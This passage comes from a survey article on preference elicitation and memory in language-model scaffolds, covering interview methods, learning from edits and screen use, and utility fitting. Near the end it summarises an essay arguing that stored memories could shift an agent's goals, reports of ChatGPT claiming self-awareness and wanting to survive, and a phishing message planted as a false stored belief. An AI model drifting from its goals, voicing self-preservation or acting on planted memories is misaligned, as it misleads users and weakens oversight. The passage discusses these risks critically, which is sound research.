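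It also matters which probabilities come from the model. The two formulas above are mathematically equal, but a language model's probabilities aren't consistent enough for this to hold in practice. Generating a hypothesis and then an answer implies a different joint distribution from generating them in the opposite order. Choudhury and colleagues use the model's uncertainty about answers, because probabilities over a few options have a clear meaning, whereas a hundred differently worded paragraphs may describe the same taste. In the animal game, using the model's uncertainty about hypotheses instead cut GPT-4o's success rate to 70%.

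Their test on film preferences began with the MovieLens ratings of 200 real users. OpenAI's o3 turned each user's ratings into a paragraph describing their taste. One model, which couldn't see the paragraph, then asked five multiple-choice questions, and another model answered them based on it. After every answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the answering model rated how well each one fit the paragraph, from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher average ratings than those from plain prompting. Choosing questions only because their answers were hard to predict did no better than plain prompting, as the ice cream example would suggest.

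The lead was smaller than in 20 Questions, and clearest when the questioner and the answerer came from different model families. The questioners were 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. None of the 200 people answered a question or rated a recommendation, so the test measures how well BED-LLM recovers a written description of a person. It might do better or worse with the actual person.

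### Training the interviewer

Because of these calculations, BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to play 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting. Several groups have instead trained models to ask better questions on their own. STaR-GATE (Andukuri et al., 2024), a successor to GATE, fine-tunes a model on interviews that went well.

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, work backwards from a complete profile. Gemini 2.0 sorts the facts in it from general to specific and writes a question for each. The program then deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. Each deletion produces a training example that pairs the incomplete profile with the question that would recover the missing fact. A small model, Gemma 7B, learned from these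 examples to ask about broad subjects such as genre and era first, and details such as humor and special effects last. It then questioned simulated film fans, and the profiles it rebuilt overlapped more with the originals, with ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, rising from 0.40 to 0.68. But ROUGE doesn't give more weight to facts that affect a decision, so in a traveller's profile, her taste in in-flight films could count for as much as her budget.

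*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) optimizes whole sequences of questions and adds a summarizer, because a long conversation can mislead the model when it does the task. Dou and Liu report a 9.32% improvement on standard elicitation benchmarks.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* proposes training a model to ask questions with high information gain. Branwen would start with many answers to personality and morality questionnaires, each labelled with the respondent's ID, and train a model to predict the ID from the answers. For each respondent, a search would then find the question that most raises the probability of the correct ID, then the next best, and so on. The resulting transcripts would be nearly optimal interviews, and a model trained on them should learn to identify a new person's type in few questions.

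So far the interviewer could ask only questions from existing tests. To get beyond them, Branwen would have the model generate perhaps 10,000 imaginary respondents, ask them many kinds of new questions, and repeat the search on their answers. The essay is a proposal and contains no experiment. Information that singles out a person may have nothing to do with their preferences. If only one respondent grew up in a certain village, asking about childhood homes identifies that respondent but doesn't help the flight program learn their preferences about price or sleep. With imaginary respondents, a question can also look informative only because the model has invented a pattern in their answers.

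### Beliefs in numbers

A trained interviewer may ask excellent questions, but its belief is still implicit, and the traveller cannot check what it has concluded about her. OPEN, which Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, tested with GPT-4, keeps the belief outside the model. GPT-4 first names ten features that might matter in the domain, such as whether a news article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The utility of an article x is then a weighted sum of its features,

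u(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θ₁₀φ₁₀(x),

where each φ is the value of a feature and each θ is a weight that the program has to learn.

The belief is a set of particles, each a complete guess at the ten feature weights. At the start, the particles vary most on the features that GPT-4 ranked highest. Each question compares two options with two features each. There are 990 such pairs, so the program can search them all for the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 puts the chosen pair into words and adds an example of each option. If the person picks option a over option b, the program weights each particle by the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice. A particle that gives a a utility 1 higher than b's gets a weight of 0.73, and one that gives it a utility 1 lower gets 0.27. The program then draws a new set of particles near those with high weights.

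About 40 people in each condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. Handa and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately. Weights learned from the questions and answers predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did when it read the same transcript. Among pairwise questions, those chosen for information gain were more informative than those GPT-4 chose freely. People who had to interpret bare lists of features, without GPT-4's wording, gave less useful answers, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

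When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of pairwise question. The full OPEN system still performed better, but it could not use free-text replies, so it could not combine the best form of question with the best form of prediction.

Handa and colleagues also had participants rank the ten features themselves, but the rankings predicted their choices poorly. This may be weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems, because OPEN's belief also predicted worse when the researchers reduced it to a ranking. The traveller may know that price matters more to her than departure time without knowing how many dollars an hour of sleep is worth to her.

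PEBOL, from Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, has no feature weights. It keeps a separate belief about each item, in the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 (complete dislike) to 1 (complete liking). Every item starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all values as equally likely. The program picks an item, and a language model chooses an aspect of it, such as patriotic themes in a film, and asks whether the user likes that. A smaller model then estimates, for every item, the probability w that its description implies the stated preference. The update is

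α → α + w, β → β + (1 − w),

and the item's expected utility is α / (α + β). If the traveller says she likes quiet mornings and w is 0.9 for the mid-morning flight, its expected utility goes from 0.5 to 1.9 / 3, or about 0.63. At w = 0.2, the dawn flight falls to 0.4.

PEBOL asks about items to find the best one, not to learn the whole utility function. To choose an item to ask about, it can draw a random utility for each item from that item's Beta distribution and pick the item with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling, or it can pick the item with the highest plausible utility. Both methods favor items that look good or remain uncertain, and ask few questions about items that are almost certainly bad.

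The tests used 100 simulated users, each of whom wanted one item out of 100. A method scored 1 for ranking that item first in its list of ten, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so random lists would average about 0.03. After ten questions, PEBOL running on GPT-3.5 averaged 0.27 on restaurants, while Gemini Pro with a plain prompt averaged 0.17. The margins were narrower on films (0.18 against 0.15) and recipes (0.17 against 0.16).

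The evidence for the belief calculation is weaker than it appears from the headline figure. Austin and colleagues found considerable overlap between their ways of picking items, and one of the balanced strategies behaved much like simply choosing the current favorite. A simpler part of the scaffold, the list of aspects already covered, had a large effect. When they removed it from the prompt, the restaurant score with Thompson sampling fell from 0.27 to 0.16, about the level of Gemini Pro with no belief calculation.

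### GUIDE

OPEN must choose its features before the person has said anything, so if what matters to the traveller isn't among them, no number of questions will uncover it. PEBOL reduces every reply to yes or no. In *GUIDE* (September 2026), Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues try to remove both limits while keeping the belief explicit. They built and tested their system on the task of choosing an investment portfolio.

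GUIDE describes each portfolio by measured features, such as volatility and fees, scaled from 0 to 1. A preference dimension combines several features:

φ(x) = Σ λₖ fₖ(x) / Σ |λₖ|,

where fₖ is a feature and λₖ says how strongly, and in which direction, it counts. The risk dimension, for instance, has λ = −1 for risk level, −0.9 for volatility, −0.6 for the share of stocks, 0.6 for the share of bonds and 0.3 for ease of withdrawal, so cautious portfolios score higher on it. A portfolio's utility is a weighted sum of its scores on all the dimensions. The belief consists of 200 particles, each a complete set of weights with a probability attached.

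Before any interview, a program looks for patterns in a national survey of American investors. For example, if people over 55 have clearly shorter time horizons than average, it proposes that as a rule. A developer can accept, edit or reject each rule, and the approved rules later adjust the belief about investors who fit them.

An interview starts with *discovery*, which lasts at least two turns. The language model looks for concerns that the current dimensions miss and proposes new dimensions to cover them. The scaffold admits a new dimension only if it refers to real features, covers something new and doesn't combine conflicting features. The program then refines the weights during *calibration*. It can ask the person to choose between two portfolios, ask which of two dimensions matters more, or ask about a rule. If the person raises a new concern at this stage, the program can return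 to discovery.

Every answer, whatever the type of question, changes the belief in the same way. The program works out how probable the answer would be under each particle and adds the logarithm of that probability to the particle's log weight:

log weight → log weight + log P(answer | particle, question).

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of a choice between portfolios. For free text, the language model instead scores the statement on every dimension, with a sign for direction. If the flight program worked this way, "I hate early starts, but I'm broke this month" might score +0.5 on late departures and +0.8 on low prices. The scaffold converts the scores into a limited change in each particle's weight, with stronger statements counting for more. This lets GUIDE use the open-ended replies that OPEN could not. However, the update depends on this conversion, and a score of 0.8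 may not carry as much evidence as the program assumes.

After many updates, a few particles may hold nearly all the probability. GUIDE then copies those particles, shifts the copies slightly, and checks the new positions against all the answers so far.

Some statements can't be expressed as weights. An investor who says "nothing above 40% risk" sets a limit, and a weighted sum would let a high enough return override it. GUIDE stores such statements as rules. A hard rule removes every portfolio that breaks it from the final recommendation. A soft rule lowers a particle's log weight by 2 × c × v, where c is the program's confidence in the rule and v is the size of the violation. With c = 0.8 and v = 0.5, the particle keeps about 45% of its weight. The program can turn a soft rule into a hard one as evidence builds up, and it relaxes a hard rule that the person's choices keep breaking.

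To choose a question, GUIDE computes the expected reduction in uncertainty about the *ranking* of the portfolios. In the flight example, suppose 150 of 200 equally weighted particles rank the flights mid-morning, dawn, midday, and the other 50 swap the first two. The uncertainty is 0.81 bits, however much the weights vary within each group. GUIDE therefore avoids questions about differences in weights that don't affect the ranking. It can still favor a question that only settles the order of two bad options, which is the kind of question PEBOL's strategies are designed to avoid.

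The program stops calibrating when this uncertainty has stayed low and stable for several turns. It then asks a few more pairwise questions, choosing those most likely to overturn its leading candidate. If that candidate still leads, the program recommends it and reports the runner-up and the gap between them. Otherwise it goes back to calibration.

### How well GUIDE found the best portfolio

Tiwari and colleagues tested the system with a catalog of 75 portfolios and five simulated investors: an aggressive young investor, a balanced mid-career one, a conservative retiree, one concerned with sustainability and one who wanted global breadth. Each investor had a hidden utility function, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions on the investor's behalf. The researchers ran each method 50 times with each investor. Each run lasted 15 turns, and the method recommended a portfolio after every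 turn. The table shows the mean regret. Its scale depends on the weights the researchers gave the investors, so the ratios between methods are more informative than the absolute values.

| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE without discovery or survey rules, pairwise questions only | GUIDE, pairwise questions only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.269 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
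| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.111 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

By turn five, full GUIDE's regret was more than 90% below that of OPEN and PEBOL. Some of that gap comes from factors other than better elicitation. GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the researchers' versions of OPEN and PEBOL ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The hidden utilities were also weighted sums of portfolio features, which is the form GUIDE assumes. OPEN had to describe each portfolio using ten yes-or-no features that GPT-5.4-mini made up.

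For a fairer comparison, the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 conduct interviews by itself, without an explicit belief about the person's utility. The results were closer. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for the aggressive young investor and the conservative retiree, and was competitive for the other three.

Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that the good start came mainly from discovery, though they credit the survey data as well. Adding the survey rules alone barely changed regret at turn one (from 0.442 to 0.444), while adding discovery too lowered it to 0.279. GUIDE also doesn't apply the survey rules until discovery is over, so the rules can hardly explain a lead at turn one, although the survey does help determine which dimensions the program starts with. The researchers didn't test discovery without the survey data, so it's unclear how much the two depend on each other.

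### Why later questions made the fit worse

Full GUIDE performed best around turn five, and by turn 15 its regret had doubled. The version limited to pairwise questions kept improving until about turn eight and then stayed level. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the difference to competition among question types. Late in an interview, a question type that the program hasn't used for a while can appear informative, and the answer then shifts weights that already fit well.

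If a program has the right model of how people answer, another answer cannot make its decisions worse on average across the people its starting belief describes. The rising regret therefore suggests that GUIDE misjudges how much evidence some answers carry. Early in an interview, the belief is so vague that an update in roughly the right direction helps, even if it's too large. Once the weights are nearly right, an update of the same size can overshoot. GUIDE is less likely to misjudge choices between portfolios, because the simulated investors chose by comparing utilities, much as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes.

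GUIDE's safeguards against repetitive questioning may add to the problem. When one type of question has dominated recent turns and is yielding almost nothing, the program suppresses it in favor of others. This makes sense if the program is stuck, but the rule doesn't distinguish being stuck from having little left to learn, which would also produce small gains.

Tiwari and colleagues recommend the full system when questions should be kept to a minimum and a simpler set of questions for longer interviews. They note that GUIDE would normally stop at a plateau, whereas the experiment ran every method for 15 turns. Stopping early would help if the stopping test triggered around turn five, but they don't report the regret at the point where it would have ended each interview. The stopping test also can't detect an answer that the program has misread, because it checks whether the 200 particles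 agree on a ranking, and a misread answer pushes all of them in the same wrong direction.

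## Learning preferences from stored interactions

An interview takes the traveller's time, and her behaviour already reveals much of what she could tell the program. She rewrites the emails it drafts, rejects a booking, or mentions in passing that her rent has gone up. A scaffold can store these events and learn from them, but it has to infer which preference, if any, each one reflects.

### Learning from edits

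*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, an early system of this kind for a writing assistant. The assistant drafts a summary or an email, the user corrects it before using it, and CIPHER infers the user's preferred style from the corrections. If the traveller gives the assistant notes for an email to a friend about a missed flight, one round runs as follows.

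1. *Retrieve.* A small language model turns the notes into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts. The scaffold finds the *k* earlier tasks with the closest vectors (*k* was one or five in the experiments).
2. *Combine.* Each earlier task has a short description of a preference attached, such as "informal, no closing". GPT-4 condenses these into one phrase covering the most common ones.
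3. *Act.* GPT-4 writes the email with that phrase in its prompt.
4. *Measure the correction.* The traveller edits the email. The cost is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that anyone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to her version.
5. *Infer.* If the cost exceeds a threshold, GPT-4 compares the two versions and writes a phrase that would explain the changes. Otherwise the scaffold keeps the phrase from step 3.
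6. *Store.* The scaffold saves the vector and the phrase for later rounds.

The model's weights never change, because Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning a separate model for every user, which is expensive and could undo the original model's safety guarantees. Users can also read the phrases and correct them. But a phrase such as "brief, bullet points" contains much less information than a utility function. It may be enough to rank two drafts, but it doesn't specify how much detail to give up for brevity.

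The tests ran for 200 rounds. GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden style preferences depended on the kind of document. For example, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a children's storytelling style for news. The table shows the total number of tokens edited.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, learned in the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
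| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. Retrieval can hardly explain the improvement on emails, because only about 26% of the documents retrieved for them were of the right kind, and a random choice among the four kinds would get 25%. For summaries, which had five kinds, the figure was 76%. Some of the improvement on emails may come from preferences that suit every kind of email, but the method that learned one preference for all of them reduced editing far less.

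The most common failure on summaries was in the inference step, where GPT-4 often missed that the user wanted brevity, even when the edits made it obvious. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROSE, a system meant to fix this. PROSE writes a text from its current description of the user's style, compares the result with what the user wrote, revises the description and tries again. It then splits the description into parts, such as "uses emojis", and has a model score how well each part fits earlier samples of the user's writing, on a scale from −2 (clearly contradicted) to 2 (clearly confirmed). It drops parts with a low average score.

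PROSE beat CIPHER by 33% across four models, the largest of which was GPT-4o. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found the original test too easy in places, because four of the five summary styles asked for some form of brevity and some styles matched what the model writes by default. In their own test, the user writes each text from scratch, so the assistant's draft cannot influence it, but GPT-4o still plays the user.

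*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) checked whether such results hold for people. It tested two simplified methods, without retrieval, on users simulated by GPT-4o and on 30 people. Both methods helped after a single edit in the simulation. With people, showing the model previous edits brought no significant improvement. A running list of inferred preferences seemed to help, but only eight people were left in that group, and they had mostly deleted sentences. In one case the model correctly noted that the user had shortened a summary, but the note didn't include any lengths, and later summaries were no shorter.

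In the experiment, GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which makes a style easier to infer. This is a reason to discount the gains that CIPHER and PROSE made with simulated users, although the experiment was small and Gröner and Chiou excluded more than half of the people who finished it.

### Learning from computer use

Edits cover only what a person does with the assistant's own drafts. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that collects evidence from everything on the screen. It takes screenshots, transcribes them with a vision model (Qwen 2.5 VL), and uses Llama 3.3 70B to write statements about the user. Each statement has a confidence score and a score for how quickly it will go out of date. When a new statement resembles old ones, the program retrieves the old ones and rewrites them.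 For example, two observations about ice cream recipes became "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with higher confidence than either had.

In the first of two studies, 18 people each gave the program 200 emails, then judged a sample of its statements and marked 76% as correct. Versions without retrieval or revision were about as accurate (73% and 74%), though people preferred the full system's statements in direct comparisons. In the second study, five people let the program monitor their screens for five days, and 79% of the statements they checked were correct.

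The figures only partly support Shaikh and colleagues' further claim that the confidence scores are well calibrated. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. It was 0.17 for emails and 0.28 for screens. Assigning every statement a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much.

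A statement can also be accurate about a person without describing their preferences. For example, "P4 is an employee at [company]" counted as correct but implies nothing about what P4 wants. In later work, *Behavior Latticing* (2026) uses screenshots to infer the motivations behind a person's behavior, and *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) links on-screen actions to a person's long-term strivings.

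The program's assistant, Gumbo, uses the statements to decide when to interrupt with a suggestion. Let P be the probability that the suggestion is useful, B the benefit if it is, F the cost of a useless interruption and M the cost of withholding a useful one. Interrupting has the higher expected utility when

P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × M, or P > F / (B + F + M).

With B = 5, F = 4 and M = 1, Gumbo would interrupt when the probability is above 0.4. Llama estimates the probability and all three values. Too many suggestions still got through, because the formula evaluates each suggestion separately and doesn't account for the tenth interruption in a minute being worse than the first. Shaikh and colleagues therefore added a limit of one suggestion per minute.

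### Preferences stated many turns earlier

A stored preference is useful only if the model applies it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2025) tests this with a benchmark called PrefEval. A user states a preference, such as a dislike of jazz. After unrelated conversation, the user asks a question whose obvious answer violates it, such as what to do in New Orleans. Most of the models, which dated from 2024, respected the preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns.

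A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences helped distinguish failures to find a preference from failures to use it. On questions about restaurants, the reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91% after ten turns, so the model could find the preference but didn't use it without the reminder. After 300 turns, about 103,000 tokens, Gemini reached only 5% even with the reminder, while OpenAI's o1-preview went from 14% to 98%. For most models, retrieving the most relevant earlier exchanges worked better than any change to the prompt.

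*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) still uses PrefEval, with 50 unrelated turns between the preference and the question that tests it. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a harder test with 100 invented users and histories of up to 247,000 tokens. Even newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed much worse as histories grew longer and when users hinted at their preferences instead of stating them.

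Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions inflate the models' scores. If three of four flights leave before 7:00 and one leaves at 10:00, a model can pick the odd one out without using any information about the traveller. When they showed the same models one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, scores fell closer to chance.

Training can make a model more attentive to preferences. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 36-billion-parameter model for respecting simulated users' preferences about how it should ask them questions. On a coding task, the share of sessions in which the model respected these preferences rose from 69% to 89%. When they rewarded only success at the task, the share fell to 57%, which suggests that training for competence alone may make a model less attentive to preferences.

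### Notes from the wrong context

Suppose the traveller's employer paid for four of her last five trips, and she took the midday flight on those four. She paid for the fifth herself and flew mid-morning. Now she asks for a flight on the same route for another trip she is paying for. She never says who is paying, so her requests all look alike. A scaffold like CIPHER retrieves all five notes, condenses them to "midday, price unimportant", and books the $320 flight. That is her worst option when she pays, so the regret is 1, the maximum on her 0-to-1 scale.

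Taking the most common preference protects against an occasional bad match, but it hurts here because most of the trips are irrelevant. Retrieving more notes would not help. The scaffold has to store the condition with the preference, as in "midday when the employer pays."

A program may learn that a preference depends on the situation only by making a mistake. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kate, whose program has noted that her favorite drink is Coke. When the program brings her a Coke while she is sleepy, she replies that she prefers tea when sleepy, and the program adds that to its notes. Until then, it had no reason to ask. Such mistakes can be worse than having no memory. In the CIPHER experiment, applying one preference to every kind of document led to 35% more editing of summaries than no learning.

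### One-off constraints

One month the traveller can't afford even $150, so she takes the $90 dawn flight. CIPHER prompts a language model for a short phrase describing the user's "generic preference". A travel version might well produce "prefers the cheapest flight", without mentioning that her budget was tight that month. If so, the program books the dawn flight again after her finances recover, with a regret of 0.4.

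If she is busy and accepts the booking, the mistake is reinforced, because CIPHER treats the absence of a correction as success and stores another copy of the phrase it used. After two such bookings, "cheapest flight" accounts for three notes and can form a majority of five. The program is then using its own choices as evidence of her preferences. Gröner and Chiou raise the same difficulty about edits, noting that a person who changes nothing may be satisfied or may not want to make the effort.

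Checking inferred preferences against earlier samples, as PROSE does, would help. Suppose the traveller paid extra for a later departure on three earlier trips, and "prefers the cheapest flight" scores −2, −1 and −2 against those trips and 2 against the latest one. The average is −0.75, so the scaffold would probably drop the phrase. But the check needs samples that she chose herself, and it would also reject a real change of taste until there were enough new bookings.

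### Outdated notes

Now suppose the traveller has a baby. She has come to prefer the dawn flight, because she is awake at five anyway and wants to be home by evening. She has told the assistant about the baby, but never in connection with flights. A search for notes on departure times returns years of "avoid early flights" and misses the conversation about the baby.

*HorizonBench* (April 2026) tests this situation with simulated histories covering months of conversation, in which a life event changes a preference and the user never states the new one. All 25 leading models tested did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they answered wrongly, every model chose the outdated preference more than 25% of the time, the rate expected if errors were spread evenly. Replacing the full history with retrieved passages lowered every model's accuracy. Mem0, a dedicated memory system,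 only matched the full history.

Liang and colleagues' program, which ran on GPT-4o, could learn by asking a question before it acted and by receiving a correction after a mistake. They tested it on fetching and placing objects for 40 simulated users, then changed the users' preferences and let it learn again. The table shows the percentage of test tasks it got right without further feedback after each round of learning.

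| Method | Original preferences | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Memory, both | 70.5 | 68.8 |

After the change, the version that learned only by asking questions did worse than a program with no memory. It asked only when its notes left a request unclear, and the old notes made every request seem clear. On a shopping task, the same version beat the program with no memory by 56.0% to 27.0%, so outdated notes aren't always worse than no notes.

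Liang and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where the notes seem to settle what to do. Without corrections, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If each correction reveals the right action and the program updates at once, it makes at most one mistake per change.

A scaffold can also let old notes fade. Shaikh and colleagues multiply a statement's relevance by e^(−2 × *a* × age in days), where *a* is its decay score. With *a* = 0.1, the relevance falls to a quarter after a week and to about 0.25% after a month. This would bury the old dislike of early flights, but also a nut allergy, unless something renewed it. (The paper's examples give lasting facts the higher decay scores, which under this formula would make them fade fastest.)

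One dawn booking doesn't reveal whether the traveller has changed or is making an exception. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that her taste has changed for good, and that otherwise she books dawn as an exception on 20% of trips. If a changed traveller always books dawn, the probability of a lasting change after one dawn booking is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.21.

It rises to 0.57 after two exceptions and 0.87 after three. But this calculation treats exceptions as independent, and a month when she is short of money could produce three cheap bookings in a row. CIPHER and the programs of Liang and Shaikh leave such judgments to the language model. Asking her would often be faster.

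### Memory and what an agent pursues

In these examples the agent still aims to please the traveller but is wrong about how. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory could also change what the agent in effect aims for. Agents that learn on the job are worth more than agents that don't, so developers will give them lasting memory. Most of what an agent learns will only make it better at its work, but some new beliefs will change how it interprets its goals. An agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AIs or animals count as people, and store that conclusion. It would then apply its instructions very differently, even though the instructions and its weights had not changed.

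If Herd is right, keeping the flight program's goal in a file that the model cannot edit offers only partial protection. If the goal were "serve the traveller's interests", a stored conclusion that her career matters more to her than rest would change every booking without changing the file. Blocking all such conclusions would also block useful learning, because the two are hard to tell apart. Herd thinks the result could be good or bad, since an agent that reflects on its values might make them more coherent in either direction.

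The evidence in the essay is anecdotal, and Herd calls it early and noisy. Some ChatGPT users reported conversations in which the model, often under the name Nova, produced claims that it was self-aware and wanted to survive, and some people suspected that its memory feature contributed. In other reports, long conversations between language models drifted into radical statements, which required no memory beyond the running transcript. Herd had not tried to reproduce either result.

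The experiments on stored preferences support part of the argument more firmly. In the fetching task, outdated notes lowered the success rate from 44.8% to 35.7% with the same model and instructions. One participant in the email study found that the program had treated a phishing message as evidence of the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. Stored beliefs can steer an agent away from what its user wants, and outsiders can plant them. But Herd worries most about an agent revising its own values through reflection, which happened in neither case. Herd proposes testing this directly by giving an agent one of the existing memory systems in a text-based virtual world and recording which beliefs it forms.

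## Fitting a utility to a model's judgments and planning with it

So far, the evidence about the traveller has come from her own answers, edits and bookings. It takes much less of her time to write one paragraph about what she wants and have a language model make all the comparisons for her. Ordinary code then fits a utility function to the model's judgments and picks the option with the highest score. The model's mistakes about her enter the utility function, and the search for the best option can make them worse.

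### DeLLMa

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. It is a six-step method designed for decisions whose results depend on something unknown, such as next year's weather.

1. *List the unknowns.* The model names several factors that could affect the person's goal, with a few possible values for each. A state is one value for every factor, so four factors with three values each make 81 states.
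2. *Assign probabilities.* The model labels each value with one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code converts the phrases to numbers, rescales them to add up to 1 for each factor, and treats the factors as independent.
3. *Sample.* Code draws states at random according to these probabilities and pairs each one with every action, so that all the actions face the same imagined futures.
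4. *Rank.* The model ranks the state-action pairs in shuffled batches of 32, according to the person's goal. Consecutive batches share a quarter or half of their pairs.
5. *Fit.* Code splits the rankings into pairwise comparisons and fits a Bradley-Terry score to each state-action pair.
6. *Choose.* Code averages each action's scores over the sampled states, which approximates its expected utility, and picks the action with the highest average.

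Suppose the traveller has a meeting at 14:00 and is choosing between the dawn and mid-morning flights. The only unknown is whether there will be a three-hour delay, which would make her miss the meeting if she took the later flight. The model calls a delay "unlikely" and an on-time departure "likely". If the code converts these words to 0.2 and 0.6, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The scores below are invented.

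| Flight | Score if on time (0.75) | Score if delayed (0.25) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-morning | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.00 |
| Dawn | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.05 |

The program books the dawn flight. If the code had converted "unlikely" to 0.1, the probability of a delay would have been 0.14, and the mid-morning flight would have scored higher, 1.43 to 1.11. The booking therefore depends on the table that converts words to numbers, which the traveller never sees.

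This design keeps probabilities and utilities separate, so a person who disagrees with a decision can find out which of them is responsible. The decision alone doesn't reveal this because, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains, the same choice can fit different utilities if the beliefs behind it differ. A traveller who put the chance of a delay at only 10%, but scored the missed meeting at −7, would also choose the dawn flight, by 1.14 to 1.10.

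The fifth step is the weakest, because Bradley-Terry scores don't separate strong preferences from consistent answers. The model may rank the missed meeting last every time, whether the traveller would have to make an awkward phone call or would lose her job, and the fitted score would be much the same. An expected utility calculation has to distinguish these two cases. Lottery questions would do that, but DeLLMa collects only rankings.

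Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on two tasks. In one, GPT-4 read summaries of a US government report on the fruit market from September 2021 and chose what a Californian farmer should plant to earn the most the following year. In the other, it chose which stock to buy on December 1, 2023 and sell at the end of the month. Each task had 120 problems, built from seven fruits or seven stocks. With its best settings, DeLLMa picked the best option in 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview picked the best option in 33.3% and 35.0%. Plain prompting often led models to repeat the report's sentiment. GPT-4, for example, assumed that high grapefruit prices would last, although they followed a year of extreme weather.

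These figures are less impressive than they look. The fruit problems are all the possible combinations of two or more of the same seven fruits in the same year, so a method that correctly identified the single best fruit would solve 63 of the 120. The probabilities also made little difference. In a smaller version of the fruit test, GPT-4 scored 60.0% with its own forecasts and 58.3% when Liu and colleagues made all values equally likely. This suggests that most of the benefit came from comparing concrete scenarios. (Claude 3 depended more on its forecasts, falling from 40.8% to 32.5%.)

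Both tasks also had goals measurable in dollars, so the tasks tested forecasting more than knowledge of a person's preferences. The closest thing to a test of preferences was when Liu and colleagues judged pairs of outcomes themselves. They agreed with GPT-4 on 70.4% of pairs and with each other on 77.5%.

### Weights or a tournament

DeLLMa can handle only a handful of actions. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) deals with choices among hundreds or thousands of options, with no uncertainty. The person describes what they want in a paragraph, and the program may call the model only a limited number of times, 25 in the main experiments. The paper proposes two methods.

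In LISTEN-U, the model builds an explicit utility function by reading the paragraph and giving a weight to each numerical attribute, such as price or number of stops. Code scales every attribute from 0 to 1, computes the weighted sums, and finds the top option. The model then sees that option with its real values and any accompanying text, criticizes it, and revises the weights. If the top flight is cheap but has two stops, the model can put more weight on stops and the code searches again.

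LISTEN-T has no formula. It draws 24 random batches, usually of 32 options, and has the model pick a winner from each. The last call picks the overall winner from these 24. The model never has to state how much a stop is worth in dollars, but it may never see the best option. With 4,938 options, the chance that a particular one appears in at least one batch is

1 − (1 − 32/4,938)^24 ≈ 0.14.

With 216 options it is about 0.98.

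Jovine and colleagues tested LISTEN-U and LISTEN-T with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on two flight searches, a choice of headphones and a university exam timetable. For each, one experienced person wrote the paragraph and ranked 11 to 16 of the options. Both methods generally matched or beat simpler ones, including giving the model the whole list at once. LISTEN-U did best when a weighted sum fit the person's preferences, and LISTEN-T was more reliable overall.

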